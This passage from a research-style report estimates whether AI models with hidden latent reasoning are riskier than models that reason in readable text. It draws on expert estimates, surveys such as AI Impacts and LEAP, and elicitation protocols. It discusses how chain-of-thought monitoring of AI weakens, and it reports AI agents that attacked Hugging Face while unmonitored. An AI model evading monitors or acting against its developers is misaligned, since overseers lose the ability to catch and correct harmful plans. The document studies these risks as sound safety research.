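He attributes the difference from language models to imitation. A language model trained on text where people write a certain phrase in a certain context becomes more likely to write it there too, whereas a person who overhears the phrase may just be puzzled by it. Imitation gave language models useful abilities long before they could have developed them without it, and a brain-like agent would not have that early advantage.

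The rest of Byrnes's case is about motives. Reinforcement learning would be much more central to a brain-like agent than it is to a language model, and he thinks that more of it generally makes a system less safe. An agent trained mainly on rewards learns whatever behavior gets rewarded, while a model trained mainly on human writing picks up human behavior as well as human knowledge.

One critic accepts that a new paradigm could arrive but expects the change to be gradual. Developers would first build a weak, inefficient version, probably combine it with language models, and need enormous computing power to run it. The critic's evidence includes AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its record suggests that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes roughly 30 to 300 times more computation. Another commenter adds that evolution works in small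 steps, so the brain's methods must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared.

Byrnes doubts that developers could make progress smoother by adding imitation, because he expects it to hinder a brain-like learner. A third commenter compares the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

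The Go figures cover only part of the disagreement. They show how performance grew with computation once DeepMind had a working algorithm, whereas Byrnes's 30 person-years concern the research needed to get one. A company that already owned large data centres might also need only months to increase its computation a hundredfold. The figures count against an overnight jump but are compatible with a slower one that still leaves little time to react.

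The same critic offers several probabilities, which is rare in this debate:

- about 65% that language models, including those trained further by reinforcement learning, are the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), given that AGI arrives before 2035;
- about 10% that a new paradigm or a sudden algorithmic advance produces a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% that this happens at any point before extreme superintelligence;
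- about 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips, or their equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

The critic describes the 65% as not very well considered, and could imagine it moving anywhere between 30% and 90% on reflection. Averaging it with other people's answers would hide that uncertainty. The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. Tech Brew reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared after Astra's launch that AGI had arrived. On his definition, the question is already settled in favour of language models. The critic was using a stricter definition, the full automation of AI research.

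None of the three numbers is a probability of harm. The remaining 35% covers every route other than language models, including brain-like agents. Byrnes gives no percentage for how much more dangerous such agents would be. Although he disagrees with most of his field about where AI is going, he wrote in another exchange that he would be only "slightly less concerned" about existential risk if he thought systems like language models were sufficient for transformative AI.

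### Herd's estimates with and without readable reasoning

Seth Herd, who works on how to align AGI built from language models, has come closest to answering the question directly. In a forum comment, he put the chance of outright alignment failure at 40–60%, rising to 60–80% if developers lose the chain of thought. By alignment failure he means that people fail to give such a system goals they can live with. Even when he was as generous as possible to the assumptions of colleagues who think alignment is easy, he couldn't get the risk of disaster below about 10%, or perhaps 20% if the chain of thought is lost.

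His reason is that every plan he knows of for aligning such systems is unreliable and benefits immensely from reasoning that is at least somewhat faithful, so removing the readable text would make those plans much worse.

The increase is 10 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other, but the two are almost the same when expressed as odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. A 10% chance of failure gives odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. A 20% chance gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, which is 2.25 times as high.

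| Starting view | With readable reasoning | Without it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most generous assumptions | 10% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Herd's own, low end | 40% | 60% | 2.25 |
| Herd's own, high end | 60% | 80% | 2.67 |

Herd's numbers imply that losing readable reasoning slightly more than doubles the odds of failure, whether one starts out optimistic or pessimistic. He didn't present them this way and may not have intended the pattern, but the multiplier is useful because an expert who rejects his 50% could still accept the multiplier and apply it to a lower figure.

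Herd's estimates have no end date, and he doesn't say whether the two cases involve equally capable models. "Losing" the chain of thought, like "neuralese", could mean either a new architecture or garbled text. His wording suggests a causal estimate more than a conditional one, because he imagines removing the text and considers what would happen. The ranges leave out catastrophe after alignment succeeds, which he considers a substantial possibility. The estimates are also one person's view, from a comment written mainly to persuade others to keep the chain of thought.

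### Whether architecture is the main problem

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees that monitoring is likely to get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", Kahn reports. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation because it had just been criticised for an architecture, but there is some independent support for it. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning was still legible. If three companies see the same trend and only one has reportedly adopted looping, looping is unlikely to be the whole cause. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the companies keep their designs largely secret.

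Raschka suspects that stronger models write less anyway, and argues that a larger model would have the same effect as extra loops. Developers regularly release larger models without anyone calling it a change of paradigm. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, also regards the general growth of capability as the dominant problem for oversight. He ranks the report's specific pathways second, because he considers them more acute but perhaps easier to prevent.

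Deployment may matter even more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did much of their reasoning in text, but no one was reading it. OpenAI has since said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. An expert who expects companies to be this careless should see a smaller difference between text reasoning and latent reasoning, at least for catching a bad plan in time.

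Some critics go further and consider reliance on the chain of thought a hazard in itself. They think it is too brittle to build a safety strategy on, and one of them suspects that readable text leads people to overestimate how well they understand a model. These concerns would be a reason to expect less benefit from text reasoning. They would make latent reasoning the safer choice only if developers became much more cautious without readable text, and commercial incentives give little reason to expect that.

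One of Byrnes's readers asked why an unknown route to AGI should be harder to control than a language model. The reader argued that developers want systems they can control, so the designs they settle on might well have favourable properties. Byrnes replied that he was comparing language models with a particular alternative that relies more heavily on reinforcement learning, not with a complete unknown.

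His answer defends his view of brain-like agents but does not refute the reader's point about other designs. Events of the past year weaken that point somewhat. Davies and Bearman observe that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor, and they infer that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Developers do want control, but they will evidently give up some of it for other things.

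### Comparisons across several architectures

Sheffield and colleagues cover more designs than anyone else, and they add verbal judgements to their calculations of depth. They are most concerned about scaled-up versions of COCONUT and the full-bandwidth transformer. Unreadable memory banks concern them somewhat less, because these pass hidden information between sessions instead of between steps of thought. They find most kinds of test-time training much less worrying than COCONUT, but they think the kind with advance training could become about as dangerous as a limited form of latent recurrence. They expect concern about looped transformers to rise roughly with depth.

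This is one group of researchers' ranking of how hard the designs would be to oversee, and the group shares an outlook. It gives an order and some sense of the gaps, but "somewhat less concerning" could mean a risk of 9% or 3% instead of 10%. It also leaves out brain-like agents. Byrnes thinks their danger comes mainly from their goals and how quickly they arrive, and opaque depth doesn't measure either of these.

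No published study appears to have asked the same experts for the probability of the same harm under several architectures. The existing numbers can't be combined to fill this gap. The 65% that Byrnes's critic gives for language models can't be multiplied by Herd's 40–60%, because the critic's figures assume AGI before 2035 and Herd's have no end date. Nobody in either discussion has given a probability of harm for the routes that make up the other 35%.

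## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

A survey can put the same question to thousands of people, which a forum discussion can't do. But almost all the questions in existing surveys are about AI in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about whether latent reasoning is more dangerous than reasoning in text.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of these surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the group, wrote in her methodological *FAQ* of October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The newest published results appear to be from 2023.

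Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In 2022 they wrote to researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) answered. In 2023 they added four more venues, and AI Impacts counted 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 responses (15%). The invitation offered payment and described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk.

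Every respondent gave a probability that the long-run outcome of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median in 2023 was 5%. Each also answered one of three similar questions, assigned at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
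|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so the third outcome can't be more likely than the first, yet its median is twice as high. The doubling exaggerates the difference in answers. If most people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more, and the share who did so differs by only 4 points between the two questions. With 1,321 people answering one question and 661 the other, chance could produce a gap of that size. The medians differed in the same direction in 2022, though, in much smaller groups. Naming a mechanism may push answers up a little, and a question about models with hidden reasoning would also name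 one.

Wording had a far larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The researchers don't know the cause, but they point out that only the first group read an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that only the second group had just thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

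Even the answer format affected the estimates. Half the respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. A difference between two architectures could easily be smaller than that gap. It would therefore be a mistake to compare one survey's estimate for language models with another's estimate for brain-like agents and attribute the difference to the architectures.

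In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents a question closely related to the readability of reasoning. They asked how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. About 61% of respondents put the chance at 40% or lower, and 20% called it likely or very likely.

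Someone who shares that pessimism might expect latent reasoning to do less damage, because on this view users won't get the true reasons from any kind of model. But the question sets a higher standard than monitoring needs. A monitor can catch a plan to sabotage a test from a few incriminating sentences, even if the rest of the text misdescribes how the model reached its decision. The respondents also answered in October 2023, before long written reasoning became standard in leading models, so few can have been comparing it with a latent alternative.

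In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues report a question about what drives AI progress, which had respondents imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. New architectures are one part of progress in algorithms, so this is some evidence against the idea that a clever design will suddenly overtake everything else. The evidence is weak, because so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace, Stewart and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

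### Doubts about current approaches

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked more directly about paradigms in the survey that accompanied its 2025 report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, of whom about 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America. The Decoder gives no response rate.

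More than 60% also thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would work with explicit symbols and rules as a computer program does. This view about architecture is hard to apply to the comparison here because a chain of thought consists of symbols, and a respondent might or might not have counted it as symbolic.

The phrase "current approaches" is just as vague. A looped transformer trained on text could count as a scaled-up version of what existed in 2025 or as something new. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field, and some of the 76% may have changed their minds. Even if they are right about what AGI will require, we can't infer from their answer whether the missing ingredient would make AI more dangerous or how long it will take to find.

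People often do read the result as a reason to expect a long wait. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). His argument uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted for t years will probably last about t years more. One standard way to put the rule into numbers is:

P(it ends within r years) = r / (t + r)

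Researchers introduced the transformer nine years before he wrote. If nothing as important has replaced it since, the chance of such a replacement is 3/12, or 25%, within three more years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. If AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, sixteen years have passed and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five more. Many people who expect language models to be enough also think AGI is about five years away.

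Alexander treats these waits as upper bounds, because the field has many more researchers than it used to and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects a new paradigm to become powerful quickly once someone finds it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to scale it up, and they now have the computing power.

The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 27 years away. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a gap of more than four decades, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, although the later gaps are much shorter. His calculation also assumes that one advance of the right size will be enough, but AGI might need two, or the next one might be useful for something else. The argument still shows that someone can agree with the 76% and consistently give AGI a substantial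 probability within five years.

This makes the unnamed alternatives more important to a forecaster comparing architectures. If a new paradigm could arrive within a few years, comparing only text reasoning and latent reasoning may leave out the design that ends up mattering most.

### Field's survey and the link between paradigm and worry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about AI paradigms and danger in one questionnaire. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

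Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. Safety researchers agreed much more than the others and were much less inclined to think that people overstate the risks.

| Statement (mean rating) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
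| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field's survey is limited evidence that the people who understand the present paradigm best find it dangerous, partly because it included so few safety researchers. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of the sample, and all nine of their mean ratings are what whole-number answers from seven people would produce (3.57 is 25 divided by 7). If there were seven, one person switching from 5 to 3 would lower the group's mean by 0.29. The gap between them and the academics is probably too large to be pure chance, but most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they may have shared teachers and reading lists as well as a profession.

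Even with a much larger sample, the pattern would have an explanation unrelated to how dangerous a paradigm is. Two researchers might both think that AGI of any kind has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose one believes existing methods are enough and gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 60%, while the other believes they aren't and gives it 10%. Their probabilities of a catastrophe from AGI built by 2040 are then 6% and 1%. The first is six times as high, although both researchers think the paradigm makes no difference to the danger once AGI exists.

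The ratings on whether AGI is too far away fit this explanation. So does the fact that a person who expects AGI soon has more reason to become a safety researcher. But the two beliefs don't always go together. Byrnes, for example, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and is more worried about the kind of AI he thinks will. One of Field's respondents complained that people wrongly assume warnings of catastrophe are only about language models.

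Field emphasises a different division, between people who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. He mapped the statements with the strongest correlations across the whole sample. These included statements about off switches, self-preservation and whether AI will have goals of its own, but not the one about existing paradigms. A researcher's view of existing paradigms may therefore be a poor guide to how worried that researcher is, despite the gap between the professions.

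### A survey that assumed the catastrophe

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a more detailed set of questions to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The 56% response rate was far higher than in the general surveys, but these people already took the risk seriously. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The scenarios included a single superintelligent system taking over, many systems gradually gaining influence, and people deliberately misusing AI. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most had little confidence in their own estimates.

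None of the scenarios specified an architecture, but someone could use the same method for one. The respondents would suppose that a catastrophe had happened and say whether the model responsible reasoned in text or in hidden states. The answers would need converting, because they run in the opposite direction from the question a developer faces. If those are the only two possibilities, then:

P(harm | latent) / P(harm | text) = [P(latent | harm) / P(text | harm)] ÷ [P(latent) / P(text)]

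Suppose an expert thinks that 60% of catastrophes would involve a latent-reasoning model. If the expert also gives latent reasoning a 60% chance of adoption, the ratio is (60/40) ÷ (60/40) = 1, and the architecture makes no difference to the risk. If the chance of adoption is 30%, the ratio is (60/40) ÷ (30/70) = 3.5. An interviewer therefore can't tell from the 60% alone whether the expert considers latent reasoning more dangerous, and would also have to ask about adoption.

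### Asking researchers to predict their colleagues

Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022 among people working on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Respondents gave their own opinion of each statement and then predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree with it. The other surveys did not collect such predictions.

Only 17% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but on average they predicted that 47% would think so. They underestimated how many of their colleagues doubted that scaling was enough. Researchers could misjudge opinion about latent reasoning in the same way. If the people who speak publicly about it are unusually worried or unusually relaxed, their colleagues may defer to a consensus that doesn't exist.

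Michael and colleagues also asked whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. One person might call a 1% chance plausible while another would want 20%, so the 36% doesn't translate into a probability of catastrophe.

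### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel, known as LEAP, is due to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of past predictions, answer alongside the experts. Panellists answer most questions with a number and can explain their reasons in writing. Repeating a question can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which a series of surveys with different respondents can't do reliably.

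The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. AGI in this wave meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the median forecasts gives a rough overall probability of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

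The same wave included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Answers that named a new architecture as necessary, or the lack of one as the obstacle, would be evidence about paradigms in panellists' own words. The Institute's summary reports the dates but gives no results for this question. The answers would not show which architectures panellists consider dangerous, since a panellist might think continual learning essential for AGI but harmless.

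A later wave included questions more directly about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance of one on that scale directly caused by AI. The Institute describes the cause only as AI, so a panellist who fears latent reasoning and one who fears criminals using an obedient chatbot could give the same number.

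### When a share of votes becomes a probability

Even a careful survey can be misreported, as happened with one of the panel's first questions. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. The Institute's report originally presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match.

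A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is a different quantity. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Titotal's example is an expert who really does give rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel will recognise it with a probability of 90% if it happens, and will wrongly choose "rapid" with a probability of 20% if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

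0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So an expert whose own credence is 23% would answer 36% even if asked directly about the panel's verdict. The actual question asked for a percentage of panellists, and the best answer depends on how the organisers score it. If 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, the expert should say 36% to minimise the average squared error, but 20%, the share in the likelier case, to minimise the average absolute error. Few people would work this out during a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question, and it is impossible to know which question the others thought they were answering.

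The Institute corrected the wording of its report. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the design, saying that the organisers can score a prediction of the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. He also noted that the report's main findings rested on several kinds of evidence, and titotal accepted that this was one of eighteen questions. Titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability first and then the scoreable question, much as Michael and colleagues had done with opinions.

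The later question about AGI also relies on the panel's future agreement, but its answer is a probability. The 80% is still not quite the probability of AGI, because the panel could fail to recognise AGI or declare it too early. A question about whether a latent-reasoning model had caused a disaster would have the same problem, since investigators might never agree on the cause.

### What a general survey can't supply

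None of these surveys included a question about the risk under each architecture, and those conditional probabilities cannot be recovered from the published totals. An overall risk of 5% could mean 5% under both text reasoning and latent reasoning. If the two are equally likely to prevail, it could also mean 1% under text reasoning and 9% under latent reasoning.

Non-response is harder to fix than a missing question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of those who answered, about 1,030 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. They made up 6% of everyone the invitation reached. The true share would be 6% if everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 10%, and 91% if they would all have given at least 10%. Both extremes are very unlikely. Grace found that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of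 extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as the whole group, so that figure can't be due to enthusiasts for the subject.

That reassurance applies to AI in general and may not extend to a survey about latent reasoning. Researchers who build such models have a professional stake in the answer, those who campaign against the models have a different stake, and both groups might be more likely to respond than everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

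Organisers can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly assigned groups, as AI Impacts does. This doesn't remove the effect, and averaging the answers to two versions doesn't reveal which version is closer to the truth. Asking each person about both architectures in the same format would help more, because a habit of giving high or low numbers would affect both answers. But people who see the two questions side by side may exaggerate the difference because they assume the organisers expect one.

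Respondents' limited knowledge is a further obstacle. In Field's survey, 33% of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Opaque serial depth is a newer and more specialised concept than either, so many respondents to a fifteen-minute questionnaire would be giving a probability for something they had just read about for the first time.

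## How does structured elicitation draw a probability out of an expert?

In a structured elicitation, organisers take a small group of experts through a planned procedure. They define each question, teach the experts to express uncertainty in numbers, collect private answers with reasons, and often let the experts reconsider. Survey respondents, by contrast, usually answer alone and never hear why others disagreed. An elicitation takes days or weeks, and much of the effort goes into countering a few well-known errors of judgement.

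### What goes wrong without it

The clearest measurements are of overconfidence. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) had health experts predict rates of infectious disease and ecologists predict numbers of marine invertebrates. The experts' ranges should have contained the true value 80% of the time, but did so only 68% of the time. This was better than in earlier studies because the researchers were testing a question format meant to reduce overconfidence.

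Anchoring means starting from one number and moving too little away from it, even if the number is irrelevant. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the catch of coral trout. The 58 who stayed for a second round had seen other people's answers and comments, but they typically changed only three of their best estimates. The researchers think these participants had anchored on their first answers, though some may have found the other people's arguments weak.

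Group pressure leads people to agree with whoever is most senior or talks the most. The reef researchers found little sign of it, but their participants used code names and emailed their comments through a facilitator. A junior researcher might behave differently in a room with a lab's chief scientist.

Vague or misread questions can do more damage than any of these. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a reef study in which participants estimated the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that observers would count in a two-minute tow behind a boat. In one group the average answer was 10.16, although all but one member had said 0.5 or less. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. One participant in the study had written 60,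 explained that it was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6. A question about AI architectures that uses a term like "latent reasoning" is much easier to misread than one about counting starfish.

### Delphi

The Delphi method is a series of anonymous questionnaires. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) describes a version for estimating quantities. Experts answer alone and give reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary without names, and the experts answer again. After two or three rounds, the organisers usually take a plain average of the final answers.

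Anonymity in a Delphi is meant to make people judge an argument on its merits. The average tends to become more accurate over the rounds because the less knowledgeable participants change their answers more. However, many of the studies behind that finding tested students on short-term forecasts. Experts in a Delphi also can't question one another directly, which is a drawback when they disagree about something as complicated as how a model might hide a plan.

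### IDEA

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi method that adds a discussion between two rounds of estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adopted it for AI risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Each expert investigates the question and gives a private first estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion of the differences. The experts don't have to reach agreement. Each gives a private second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

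When the answer is a quantity, each expert gives four numbers, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value (L);
2. the highest plausible value (U);
3. a best guess (B);
4. a confidence, normally between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies between L and U (C).

Giving the extremes first makes people think about how the value could turn out surprisingly low or high before they settle on a best guess. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink every range to a common level S, usually 80% or 90%:

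Lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

Upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert predicts how many of next year's 20 leading open models will contain recurrent layers. She gives a lowest value of 4, a highest of 10 and a best guess of 6, and is 60% confident that the true number falls in that range. Scaling the distances from her best guess by 80/60 gives an 80% range of about 3.3 (6 − 2 × 80/60) to 11.3 (6 + 4 × 80/60). This adjustment is rough, and she can correct it in the second round if it doesn't match what she believes.

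Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found less overconfidence when they asked experts for a confidence level and then converted it than when they fixed the level in advance. The estimated effect was moderate, at 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible or large.

For the probability of a single event, such as a disaster, experts give the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess. The organisers drop the fourth step, a confidence rating, because it would be a probability about a probability, which most people find hard to interpret.

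### The Sheffield method

The Sheffield method, whose forms and software are called SHELF, brings experts together for a workshop. EFSA recommends no more than six to eight experts, because larger groups make discussion unwieldy. The group reviews the evidence and agrees on a plausible range for the quantity. Each expert then privately writes down a median, a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, followed by the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers, shows everyone the curves, and asks the experts to explain their differences.

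The experts finish by choosing a single set of numbers together. These numbers describe what an intelligent, impartial observer might reasonably believe after hearing all the experts, whose own beliefs can still differ. In EFSA's made-up example, four experts estimate how contaminated a food shipment will be after its journey. Their medians range from 100 to 500 bacterial units per gram, and they settle on a median of 275. When they see the fitted curve, they decide it understates the risk of high contamination and raise the median to 330. If a group can't agree, the facilitator can record a separate answer for each faction.

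*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a report on healthcare decisions, warns that seeking consensus can make the final range artificially narrow. It also says that seeking consensus can help with new technologies, because experts who each know little can learn from one another. IDEA looks like the better choice for comparing text reasoning with latent reasoning, because it keeps the discussion, and if safety researchers and designers still disagree by a factor of ten at the end, the result will show it.

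### Cooke's interviews

In Roger Cooke's method, the experts may meet for training and discussion, but each then gives estimates in a separate interview with two interviewers, one who knows the subject and one who knows probability. For each quantity, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low. The interviewers watch for signs of bias, such as a range that is symmetrical only out of habit, and record the expert's reasons. They then send the answers back to the expert for confirmation. The final report lists the experts' names but doesn't link them to their answers.

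Some of the questions are seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The organisers can then give more weight to the experts who do better on them. Before any interviews, the organisers try out the questions on a few experts who won't be on the panel.

### Choosing a panel for text against latent reasoning

Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends 10 to 20 participants. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people combined, but 24% of the original participants withdrew after the first round. At that rate, a panel of 15 would probably still finish with about 11 members. It could consist of five people who design architectures, five safety researchers and five trained forecasters.

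The designers would know what is technically feasible, the safety researchers would know how monitoring fails, and the forecasters would have more practice at expressing uncertainty in numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants said that very few people combine deep knowledge of a risk with a good understanding of AI. They did not settle whether skilled general forecasters could replace such people on highly technical questions, so relying on forecasters alone would be unwise.

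Fame is a poor guide to who should be on the panel. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not those their peers had recommended. The participants generally knew enough to understand the questions, so these results don't show that knowledge is useless, but they are a reason to look beyond the most quoted researchers. The model designers on the panel should include some who have built latent-reasoning models and some who have avoided them, and the safety researchers should include critics of relying on the chain of thought.

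As in a survey, many of these people would have a stake in the answer. Under the Sheffield method, everyone declares such interests at the start, but having one does not disqualify them. Organisers can also invite specialists as advisers who explain the technology but give no probabilities. This role might suit a designer with an especially large financial stake.

### The question and the evidence pack

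Hemming and colleagues' guide suggests phrasing probabilities as frequencies where possible, so the organisers could put the question set out earlier this way: "Imagine 1,000 futures in which the leading model of 2030 has at least ten times the opaque depth of 2026's deepest open model. In how many do AI systems act against their developers' instructions and cause at least 10,000 deaths from 2031 to 2035?" They would then repeat the question for a leading model with at most twice the depth of that 2026 model.

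The protocols differ on when to hand out evidence. Sheffield organisers review all of it before anyone makes a judgement, because otherwise people rely on whatever they heard recently or found most striking. IDEA organisers generally withhold background data until after the first round, so that people reason independently and don't anchor on those figures.

A compromise would suit this topic, because some forecasters may never have heard of opaque serial depth. Everyone would receive definitions, diagrams of the designs and a few practice questions before the first round. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students forecasting American football.

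Panellists would receive the fuller pack after the first round. It could contain depth calculations for the main designs, the monitoring tests on DiffusionGemma, OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, and the best arguments for and against relying on action monitoring. The organisers should leave out other people's probabilities, such as Herd's 40–60% or the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey. Some panellists will already know those figures, but there is no reason to show them to the whole panel.

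### From first estimates to second estimates

For each of the two designs, each panellist now gives a lowest, highest and best guess at the number of futures in which the disaster happens, and explains why. A forecaster might say that the disaster happens in at least 5 of the 1,000 latent-reasoning futures, at most 60, and most likely 20. The table below shows invented best guesses from four of the fifteen panellists.

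| Panellist | Latent, first | Text, first | Latent, second | Text, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 10 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Safety researcher A | 200 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| Safety researcher B | 250 | 200 | 90 | 40 |
| Forecaster | 20 | 15 | 30 | 20 |

The facilitator first asks what would have to happen for the highest and lowest answers to be right. Researcher B explains that most of the deaths he imagined came from criminals using obedient models. The question excludes those deaths, so in the second round he removes 160 futures from each of his answers, and his ratio of latent to text risk rises from 1.25 to 2.25. The deaths he had wrongly included were equally likely under both designs and had obscured most of the difference he saw between them.

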